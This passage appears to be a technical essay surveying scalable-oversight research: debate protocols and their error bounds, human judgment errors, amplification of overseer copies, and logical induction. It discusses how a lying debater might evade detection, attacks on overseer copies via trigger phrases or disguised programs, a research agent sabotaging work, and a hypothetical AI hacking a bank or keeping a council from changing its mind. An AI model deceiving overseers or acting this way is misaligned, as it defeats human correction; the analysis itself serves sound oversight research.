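For rules other than a majority vote, Bob finds the probabilities by solving a small optimisation problem. He gives each of Alice's answers a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights add up to at least 1 over every set of answers whose reversal would change her conclusion. He chooses the weights with the smallest total, and picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. That total is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. In the majority-vote example, the 66 papers each get a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero, because overturning the majority requires reversing at least 17 of the 66.

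These weights are also why the protocol works. If Alice's main answer is wrong, some of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, and correcting them all would change her conclusion. The weights of the wrong answers therefore add up to at least 1, out of a total of no more than ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice must defend a false answer to a smaller question, and the same reasoning applies. After d steps, the person at the end catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

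Imagine that the question about each paper rests on 99 further papers, and so on for five steps. With a sensitivity of 4 at each step, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024. That is a small chance, but an honest Alice wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. The number of runs needed to catch a false answer 99% of the time is

ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 1/1,024) ≈ 4,700.

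Each run requires one human judgment, while the full tree has 99⁵ end points, or about 9.5 billion. At ten minutes per judgment, one person would need about 20 working weeks to make 4,700 judgments and nearly 800,000 working years to judge the whole tree.

The arithmetic is the same as for a sample of test questions with no failures, but the guarantee doesn't depend on where the questions came from. Bob makes his random choices after the question is chosen, so the bound holds for each question separately, even one picked by an opponent. Polynomial tests have the same advantage.

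Honesty is also a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, possibly in a complicated way. In this game, he needs only Alice's list of answers and the rule for combining them, and never has to work out which answers are false. According to the paper, this should make training more stable. The incentive to be honest could still be weak. In the example, a liar might win 1,023 single debates out of 1,024, so it would take thousands of debates in training to detect that honesty does better.

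### Arguments that the protocol rejects

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false answer among the 50 could overturn the majority, and a random draw would find it only 2% of the time. The sensitivity is 50. With five such steps, the chance of catching a lie would be 1 in 312.5 million per run, and Bob would need about 1.4 billion runs to be 99% sure of catching it. If the limit is 4, the protocol rejects such an argument immediately, so Alice loses even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim, unless she can establish it another way.

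*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this restriction as natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends on every item of evidence when each item rests on a fallible judgment. That seems reasonable for a question about statistics, but it leaves the protocol least able to help with close decisions, where people may want help most. The considerations for and against the two transit designs may be almost evenly balanced, for example, and a council must still choose even if the evidence is sensitive.

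Chains of deduction do badly too. If a conclusion requires all 99 subclaims to be true, any one false subclaim overturns it, so the sensitivity is 99. After five steps, ρᵈ equals the number of end points in the full tree, so random checks save nothing. Refuting such a conclusion is easy because Alice only has to show that one subclaim is false, an argument with sensitivity 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most important questions fall into two groups: mathematical arguments that depend on every step, and empirical ones that combine a lot of uncertain evidence. Debaters could then prove the mathematical parts in Lean and debate the rest. It is unclear where moral arguments belong. The case for the poor district's station might draw support from many separate judgments about fairness or depend on one principle that the rest of the argument assumes.

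### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

The work the protocol requires grows in proportion to ρᵈ, and the same paper proves that this is unavoidable for any method that learns about human judgment only by asking questions. The proof applies even when the checker sees the entire tree of subclaims, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers. For any such checker that asks m questions, some other set of human judgments reverses the conclusion, yet the checker can distinguish it from the original with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ.

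The case of 50 out of 99 shows why. The checker must distinguish a world in which all 50 papers support the claim from one in which one of them doesn't. A checker who reads ten papers has at most a 20% chance of seeing the difference if the exception is the paper they are least likely to read. The general proof extends this to every rule for combining answers and to trees of any depth. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of five steps, a checker that is right 99% of the time must ask at least 0.98 × 1,024 questions, or about 1,000. The 4,700 runs in the earlier calculation are therefore less than five times the minimum.

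The proof treats H as a black box. It also requires all the questions at the ends of the paths to be different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. If a checker knew how the answers were related, as with a low-degree polynomial, the limit might no longer apply.

Some of the most famous theorems in complexity theory use such relations to let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these theorems are false when the computation depends on a black box, which is why their own protocol needs two competing debaters. Applying the classical methods to human judgment would require reading that judgment like a program, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls implausible. For now, more ingenious rules for debaters can't remove the limit this places on the proofs, but the paper leaves open whether some weaker knowledge of how people judge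 could lead to better protocols.

### When people misjudge the small questions

So far, whatever the person at the end of a path says has counted as correct. Real people make mistakes, but stability limits the damage those mistakes do. Suppose each judgment about a paper has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that they affect 17 or more of Alice's 66 papers at once is less than one in 10¹⁸, so the majority is safe. If the mistakes are linked as badly as possible, people could get the majority wrong in almost 4% of cases. In that worst case, the error rate multiplies by 4 at every step, so to keep the final error below 1% after five steps, each judgment could be wrong at most about once in 100,000 times.

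Linked errors in Alice's evidence are much less of a problem. If all 66 papers assumed the same false theory, any paper Bob drew would give him a flaw to expose. But if the judges believed the theory too, every check would confirm Alice's answer. Irving gives the example of companies that plan to use such methods for automated safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

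Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests designing debates that survive some errors of this kind. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of μ, on which he distrusts the human answers. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, whichever questions they fall on.

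A list of all the questions in Bob's set would be far too long to write down, so Irving saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the beginning. Whenever the debate reaches a question, the judges ask Cliff whether to reject the human answer, and they reset him each time so that he can't adapt to the debate. They also ask him about random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out in advance which human judgments will matter, and this could be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to build him gradually instead, because different branches of the tree can use the same question. Irving is also unsure how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

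### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters produce

The choice of μ is crucial. It could be the natural distribution, the questions people normally get. People have experience with those, so there is some reason to think they usually answer them correctly. Or μ could be the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters bring to the judge.

Irving warns that the two distributions may be extremely different, because debaters might concentrate on strange questions that almost never come up in ordinary life. If people are wrong on one natural question in 10,000, a little over 13 bits of selection pressure could be enough to make every question in the debate one of those. Bob's random draws don't prevent this, because Alice decides how to divide the claim and therefore which questions he can draw. Developers can always learn the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but people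 have no long record of answering such questions. For either distribution, it is still an assumption that people err on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

Dai raised two objections in the comments. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be experimentally verifiable. Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions that matter have no ground truth to compare the human answers with.

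Dai's other objection was an analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program that Alice can't analyse on her own, and μ is the uniform distribution over programs. The oracle's answers about programs relevant to this one are a tiny part of all its answers, so Bob can overturn every one of them. For example, there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and with ε at 1% he could reject the oracle's answers for about 10²⁸ of them. Alice then couldn't establish a true claim, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Dai wasn't sure how relevant this was to debates with human judges. He also asked whether Bob chooses which answers to reject after seeing the question, which Bob does in the version with Cliff.

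The analogy seems to carry over to human judges. If questions about tunnels make up one in 10,000 of the questions people normally judge, and ε is 1%, Bob can reject everything people say about tunnels. Alice then can't defend any conclusion that depends on a human judgment about tunnels. The rule would be less severe if μ contained only questions that come up in debates about transit, since Bob could reject just 1% of those. But people have much less evidence about how reliable they are on those questions.

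In reply to the objection about measurement, Irving wrote that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. If they also know μ, which is hard, they can compare these answers with ordinary ones and learn something about ε. Otherwise they can choose ε by what is useful, raising it until the debates stop making progress on some task, such as safety research, and then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

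Comparing people with experts would reveal only the mistakes that experts don't make, and the mistakes that experts share with everyone else may be the most important ones in philosophy. Choosing ε by what is useful shows how many errors the work can tolerate, which may be unrelated to how many errors people make. Irving did not address the halting oracle in his reply. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single number was too simple a model because people make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and a manipulator can push their mistakes in a chosen direction.

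### Learning from an imperfect judge

The theorems about how to play a debate mostly take the judge as given, while real debaters have to learn during training what persuades the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), studies this learning problem. They also doubt that superhuman AI will get its advantage from solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, and think it more likely that an AI will have learned facts about the world that people don't know.

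In their model, two debaters face a series of questions. For each one, the Proposer suggests an answer, the Responder argues against it, and both hear the judge's verdict. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges, and they never see the correct answers. The researchers count how often the Proposer's suggestion is wrong.

In one example, a single yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and there are two possible arguments. The strong argument makes the judge give the correct answer whatever the Responder says, while the weak one makes the judge accept what the Responder says. The Proposer has a 1/4 probability of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder then agrees every time, the mistake is never corrected.

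That Responder's strategy is optimal by the usual standard, which is to minimise the number of losses in the worst case. Every other strategy is too, because any Responder loses every round against a perfect Proposer. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. A Responder who minimises this number always contradicts the Proposer, who then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

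Even with the better standard, competition can be a poor way to learn. In another example, competing debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to discover what the judge thinks make at most one mistake. The theorems about dominant strategies still hold, because they describe the best way to play once the debaters know the game. But the example suggests that debaters may be slow to reach the right equilibrium even when the game has one. Cooperation is also risky, since the result assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer.

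Errors by the judge are more damaging here than in ordinary learning. Suppose the debaters could learn a subject from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes. If k of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the debaters may be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to k·d. In the corresponding problem where a learner sees labels that are meant to be correct, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes and some smaller terms. If d is 20, five wrong verdicts could lead to about a hundred mistakes in a debate.

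Wrong verdicts can remove all of the debaters' advantage over guessing. For one set of judges, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. But if about 100 of 300 verdicts are wrong, and the errors fall in the worst way, every possible strategy makes at least 150 mistakes on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. These examples are constructed, and a real judge may be easier to learn from, but they show that a low rate of human error does not guarantee a low rate of error in the trained system.

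### From M(H) to the ideal group

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows that a developer would need more than the theorems. It argues that a research agent won't sabotage its work, based on four main claims: the agent has become good at debate, a good debater is mostly honest, the agent stays honest while it is in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems support the second claim. Those available in 2025 gave a guarantee on average, which fits the limited error rate that Buhl and colleagues wanted to establish. A guarantee for every question would strengthen the second claim but not the other three.

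It is difficult to tell whether training has produced good debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that Alice's average score should stay below a known threshold if she can't give correct and stable arguments, so developers could use her score to judge whether training succeeded. But this test is reliable only if Bob plays well, because Alice could score highly with false answers against a poorly trained Bob.

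The theorems bear on whether training for debate produces something close to M(H). Irving notes that whether M(H) is safe is a separate question, and the theorems assume that the rule for combining answers is right. In the example of the 99 papers, everyone agrees that a majority of correct papers settles the matter. If the field tends to publish only favourable results, M(H) can reach a false conclusion, and a flawless debate will reach the same one.

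Dai's ideal group could notice the bias and decide to weigh the papers differently. It could also question the judgments that H treats as final, or spend a year learning something that no short answer conveys. M can do these things only as far as its instructions and the people at the ends of its paths allow. With P for debate's distribution of answers and T for the group's, total variation distance (TV) obeys the rule

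TV(P, T) ≤ TV(P, M(H)) + TV(M(H), T).

The theorems can guarantee that the distance between P and M(H) is very small, in some cases on every question, but none of them limits the distance between M(H) and T. Suppose the ideal group would insist on a station for the poor district in 90% of runs, and the full tree of arguments in only 60%. A debate that agrees perfectly with the full tree still has a discrepancy of 0.3 from the ideal.

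## Arguments from how the reasoner is built

Another kind of argument is based on the parts of a reasoner and how they fit together. If every part is trustworthy, and combining the parts preserves this, then the whole reasoner is trustworthy even on questions nobody has tested. Christiano sketched two arguments of this form in October 2016. Both, like his later reply to Dai, are about keeping a system corrigible rather than matching the target.

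### Outvoting a rare failure

Amplification on its own makes rare failures more common. Suppose ten copies contribute to a decision, each fails one time in a hundred, and any failure spoils the result. The team then fails almost 10% of the time. Reliability amplification is the attempt to repair this. Christiano's scheme for a single decision has four steps:

1. Draw three copies and let them talk for a while.
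2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. The probability that at least two of the three copies are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the two good copies can't recognise a bad proposal, a random choice picks it a third of the time, so the failure rate is still ε. If they always recognise it, the failure rate falls to about 3ε².

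In that best case, voting can more than make up for the damage. If a vote of three replaces each of the ten copies, and the resulting team becomes the copy for the next round, a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. But a rate of 5% rises to 7% after one round. The rate falls only if it starts below about 3.5%.

Engineers use the same voting method on computers, where all the working machines agree because a calculation has one correct result. But an open question may have many good answers. If a copy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and nobody can tell them apart, no vote will reduce the failure rate below 1%. Plans with several steps are also a problem, because the copy that proposed the first step may be the only one that can identify the next. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also persuade them to agree with it.

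Voting among copies of a reasoner can give a worst-case guarantee. Suppose each copy has at least a two-thirds chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of 101 copies is then wrong less than once in 3,000 times on any such question. But this assumption is itself a claim about every question. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes a wrong answer more likely when the question itself misleads most copies. If each copy has a 90% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 97% of the time.

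### Questions too simple to contain an attack

Security amplification deals with errors that a question causes, including attacks that make a copy stop cooperating. Christiano wants a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

His argument is an induction on complexity. Let k⁰ be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to divide any further, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. Suppose kᴬ is larger than k⁰. The group can then divide any question of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece is below kᴬ, where there are no attacks. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. Developers could next build a group out of groups, and continue until attacks are too complex for anyone to find. The argument needs five things:

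1. a procedure for dividing questions, for which Christiano proposed meta-execution;
2. a measure of complexity;
3. grounds for believing that every question above k⁰ divides into strictly simpler ones;
4. grounds for believing that all questions below k⁰ are safe;
5. grounds for believing that the group is corrigible whenever all its members are.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagines picking a question at random. He might sometimes type random letters or ask about an event in his life. But half the time he would first pick another random question, and then pick one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If this process produces the question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

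k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question that appears once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits. His measure of selection pressure uses the same μ.

Because μ often picks subquestions, we can sometimes prove that a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. Suppose that every question has N subquestions, and that the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the subquestion Q′. Then

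μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The 2 is there because Christiano picks a subquestion only half the time, and the N because he picks this one out of N. So Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if the sum in brackets is more than 2N times μ(Q₁). With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵. Someone who sees only the subquestion must therefore have no more than about a one-in-32 chance of guessing the original, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information.

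For example, "What does [red] cost to build?" could come from a question about trams, schools or dams. If 64 equally likely questions of 40 bits lead to it, its complexity is at most 39 bits. If only eight do, the formula's upper limit is 42 bits, so the subquestion might be more complex than the original. A subquestion that repeats an unusual passage from the original has the same problem, because few other questions could have produced it. Pointers help because a copy sees "[red]" instead of a hundred pages.

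The argument also works only if the pieces become simpler quickly. If each division removed only one bit, getting from 100 bits down to 27, which is roughly what Christiano's test budget covers, would take 73 levels. With 16 subquestions at every level, the tree would have about 10⁸⁸ end points. Developers could avoid building the tree by training a model to imitate the group after each round. But training can introduce new weaknesses, and Christiano says his method removes only those that come from the human. He also said that his definition of complexity could not be the right one, and hoped somebody would find a better one.

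### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses, without claiming to prove that it works on any of them.

The simplest example is a magic phrase. A copy might fail whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the words "not playing solitaire". If nobody knows this, nobody can filter the phrase out. In meta-execution, a copy given a sentence containing the phrase would receive a pointer to a list of words instead of the sentence itself. Other copies would each read one word, and together they would build a description of the meaning, such as "the claim that [x] does not have property [y]", so the group could understand the sentence without any member reading it.

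The phrase could still turn up later by accident, or because an attacker steered the group towards it. Christiano answers that the copies can word their messages partly at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation in which the group is likely to produce that odd phrase, which is probably much harder than typing it. Random wording wouldn't help if the trigger were a common phrase such as "one more". In a very long computation, even a rare phrase will probably appear somewhere by chance, but voting can deal with such failures.

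An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to guard against, because somebody eventually has to judge whether it is sound. The group can make this judgment more abstract by asking "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and then examining its record of the steps. If a step persuaded the group for a bad reason, dividing it more carefully might reveal this. But an attacker might construct an argument that still convinces the group when it reviews how it became convinced, and again when it reviews that review. No number of further reviews would make such an argument harder for the attacker to use.

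Christiano found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like this. He was also unsure whether it would be fair to call an argument unreasonable if it survived every review. That doubt is sensible if the standard is whatever the group would endorse on reflection, but less comforting if the standard is Dai's ideal group. If every copy assumes that future passengers count for nothing, an argument against building a tunnel could rely on that assumption and pass every review because the reviewers share it. The ideal group might have rejected the argument after a year of discussion.

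The third weakness is a broken intuition. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds but can't explain how, and a few of these answers may be badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics over a thought experiment about simulations and torture. The group can't break the intuition into parts, but it can vary the details at random, look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable in this case, compare reactions to similar cases, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among many.

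These precautions would catch an intuition that depends on an irrelevant detail, but not one that is wrong in the same way in every variant. Christiano again wondered on what grounds anyone could call that a weakness. In both cases his defence covers only errors that the copies would recognise on further thought.

### Skills that nobody can divide

Some abilities can't be split into smaller tasks. Dai's example is translation. A translator has learned from thousands of sentences, can't write down most of what they know, and can use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. If each copy of the translator sees only one word, the group translates worse than a single copy that sees the whole sentence.

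Christiano accepted this and proposed to divide the tasks anyway. After enough rounds, the group might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions would replace the original human. He thought this might be enough, provided that many copies of the weaker overseer could still work out anything that can be learned by reasoning. The copies could relearn French from books and speakers and store what they learned as messages. They would have to weigh the value of each outside source against the risk that it would mislead them.

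Dai replied that helping people may itself be a skill like translation. He argued that helping someone while leaving them in control requires working out what they want, guessing what their ambiguous requests mean, and balancing those requests against their values. Much of this relies on knowledge that nobody can put into words. An overseer who learned the skill in small pieces would take requests too literally. If a council asked for "the cheapest way to get people across the river", the overseer might recommend a footbridge and miss that the council had commuters in mind.

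Learning these skills later from outside experts doesn't obviously solve the problem. A large question may contain an attack on the expert who sees it, but if the group shows the expert only small pieces, it won't get the knowledge it wanted. Dai saw no safe way to learn corrigibility. Christiano partly answers this by counting a well-meant misunderstanding as a lack of competence, not as incorrigibility. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano thought that a capable agent would probably avoid that mistake, and that people could recover if it didn't.

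An argument can change how a listener thinks in ways the listener can't write down, and short-lived copies lose these changes too. If the goal is measurable, such as an accurate forecast of passenger numbers, the group may find the answer another way. The loss matters much more if the group has to reach the conclusion a particular person would have reached, as it must for the discrepancy from the target to be small.

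### Good parts and a bad whole

The induction also requires that corrigible members always form a corrigible group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questioned this in an exchange with Christiano that the institute published. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce sensible replies in Chinese. If the room ordered a meal, the order would reflect the rulebook, not the person's taste. A group of copies might likewise carry out a clever plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not influence it.

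Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming that a system of aligned neurons is aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation and combine them without adding any. He gave an example in which two seemingly harmless questions could add it. One copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks another copy "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the user is a council, the best plan by that fixed description might be to stop the council from changing its mind. Christiano would instead ask what to do given a best guess about the values, so that the answer allows for error in the guess. His argument therefore relies on people knowing which questions to avoid, which he regards as an unsolved theoretical problem.

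Another critic argued that because meta-execution can carry out any computation, given enough copies, an attacker might hide a program in the input and get the group to run it, even though each copy sees only a harmless step. Hackers already do something similar with return-oriented programming, in which they make a program run fragments of its existing code in a new order. Each copy's narrow view protects it but also makes the attack harder for the group to notice. A copy that could read the whole message might see that it is a disguised program, but one that only compares two numbers cannot.

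Large organisations offer some everyday evidence. One critic who had worked in and around several said that most people there meant well, but the organisations still performed badly. The critic thought this was because good ways to divide a problem are rare, and a manager who lacks expertise often can't tell which subordinate has it. A defender of HCH replied that its copies share the same values and could spend more than 99% of their time checking each other. That would remove office politics and many careless mistakes, but the copies would still have to think of the right things to check. Ought's difficulty with short arguments is similar evidence, but only about people who were new to the task.

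Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution can't work on its own.

ARC has made a related point about neural networks. Checking neurons one at a time would not rule out deception, because a single neuron is too simple to be deceptive and deception lies in how the neurons interact. The parts have to be harmless individually and also unable to cause harm together, for example because they are independent of each other. Copies in a meta-execution tree are not independent, since they pass messages and all come from the same model.

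### An ideal with a formal definition

All these arguments leave the copy's inner workings unexplained. A white-box argument would define good reasoning and prove that an algorithm approximates it. The most developed example is about mathematical statements, not policy or ethics.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked what probabilities a reasoner should give to statements it hasn't had time to prove. Standard probability theory can't answer this because it requires certainty about anything that follows from logic alone. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

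Their answer treats probabilities as prices in a market:

1. A theorem prover slowly produces a growing list of proved statements.
2. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollars for every statement φ. The price is its probability for φ.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at those prices. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while the possible losses do not.

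A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this condition for any theorem prover.

This condition implies many things, including that the price of every statement must eventually settle. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle. The trader's profit would grow without limit, while they would never risk more than 40 cents of their own money. The condition rules out such a trader, so the price cannot keep swinging this way.

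The prices settle at limiting values P∞, which serve as the ideal. They obey the laws of probability, give every provable statement a probability of 1, and never become certain about a statement that nobody can prove or refute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, also compare them with Solomonoff induction. If M(x) is the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to a sequence of bits x, then for some positive constant C and every x,

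P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x).

If C were 1/1,024, the limit would never do worse than Solomonoff's method by more than 10 bits of surprise in total, however long the sequence. It does better on sequences that encode complete versions of arithmetic, because it gives them some probability and Solomonoff's method gives them none.

A computer can also approximate M(x) more directly, by running every program of up to n bits for n steps and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. As n grows, this total rises towards M(x). But a ten-bit program that has printed nothing so far might still print x after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which would add about 0.001 to the total. Since no general method can determine which programs will eventually print x, nobody can tell in general how far the total is below M(x).

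### Why the limit is not enough

A limit theorem makes a promise about every statement, which no sample of test questions can do. But the promise is only that for each statement φ and each tolerance δ there is some day after which

|Pₙ(φ) − P∞(φ)| ≤ δ.

The day may be different for each statement, and the theorem does not limit how late it can be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could therefore replace its first trillion days of prices with nonsense, and every theorem about its limit would still hold. If a council has to decide on day 1,000, the inductor's answer could be as far from the ideal as possible.

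Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program, prg, that takes a number and returns a number. A reasoner could be certain that prg(7) is 0 and also certain that it is 1 until it finished running the program, and still have perfect beliefs in the limit. They therefore prove stronger results about sequences of statements. If the statements follow a pattern that a computer can generate quickly, a logical inductor learns to assign the nth statement a reasonable probability by about day n, often long before anyone could prove it. Those results still allow any finite number of mistakes, which could include a mistake on every question that people in a city will ever ask.

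Perhaps someone could add a rule that states, for each φ and δ, how many days are enough. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable rule can do this in general. To see why, suppose there were one. We could write a program R that works as follows:

1. R forms the statement "R stops and answers yes".
2. It uses the rule to find a day on which the price of this statement is within 0.25 of its limit, and calculates that day's price.
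3. It answers "no" if the price is above 0.5, and "yes" otherwise.

Every step takes finite time, so R stops. If it answers "yes", the statement is provable and the limit is 1, so the price was at least 0.75 and R should have answered "no". If it answers "no", the limit is 0, so the price was at most 0.25 and R should have answered "yes". Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no such rule.

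Bounds may still exist for particular kinds of question, and a limit theorem rules out errors that last forever. However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and the bounds on its convergence are poor. It is also not fully white-box, and they concede that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

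Ethical questions add a further difficulty. A bad price on a provable statement eventually loses money because the theorem prover settles every such statement in time. Nobody has an equivalent for settling how much a station in a poor district is worth. If a statement about that worth can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, the guarantee that the reasoner will not become certain about it in the limit is little help to a council.

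### A small core of reasoning

Christiano suggested something between an opaque copy of a human and a complete theory of good reasoning. If the impoverished overseer is enough, a group could reason about anything humans can reason about by looking things up often enough in a table of all the questions below k⁰ and a human's answers to them. He calls such a set of questions a core for reasoning.

If people can reason about anything at all, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. The challenge is to find a small core. At 200,000 questions a year, one person would need 5,000 years to check a table with a billion entries, but only about a day to check one with a thousand, and several people could then argue about each entry. Christiano thought that finding an explicit core was the most likely way for research in MIRI's style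 to be useful. He expected the core to describe how people go about answering questions such as which decision theory is right, not to contain the answer. He put the chance at about 50% that amplification, if it works well, will use an explicit core that people understand. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messy one learned from humans.

A small core can still be unsafe. The NAND gate, for example, is a tiny core for computation that outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Its four-row table is easy to understand completely, but people can build any program out of NAND gates, including a harmful one. An explicit core would let people check every entry, which covers the fourth requirement of the induction. The fifth would still need a proof about how the entries combine.

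A core that people wrote to be readable would at least be easier to analyse than a trained network. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its outputs. ARC acknowledges that if a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to watch the structure form during training. A readable core would not have this problem, though a model trained to imitate it might.

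Safety engineers can benefit from a small part that they understand completely, even if the rest of the system is opaque. *Reasoning about the Reliability* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) considers systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. One is conventional and presumably contains faults, so engineers can claim only that it is reliable. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that they can plausibly claim it is perfect.

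Suppose the conventional channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 10 million. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates doesn't apply, because a channel without faults has no difficult inputs to share with the other. But the 1 in 1,000 figure expresses confidence in an analysis, and people could be wrong about it.

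A small core could serve as the simple channel by checking whether an AI's proposal would take a decision away from humans, and blocking it if so. That suits Christiano's narrower aim of keeping people in control. It is less useful to someone who needs a correct answer, because blocking a wrong answer about the transit designs doesn't supply the right one.

Dai himself mentioned one way in which a white-box account could make up for the lack of data about the ideal group. If people had a formal definition of good reasoning, they might be able to show that both the procedure and the ideal group approximate it. Let W be the distribution of answers that the definition gives. The discrepancy then obeys

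TV(P, T) ≤ TV(P, W) + TV(W, T).

If the core were explicit, mathematicians could try to prove that the distance between P and W is small on every question and after a finite time. The distance between W and T depends on what people would come to believe, so showing that it is small requires an argument about human deliberation. If the core ignored the fairness considerations that lead the ideal group to insist on a station, the distance between W and T would be large, and no proof about the procedure could reduce it.
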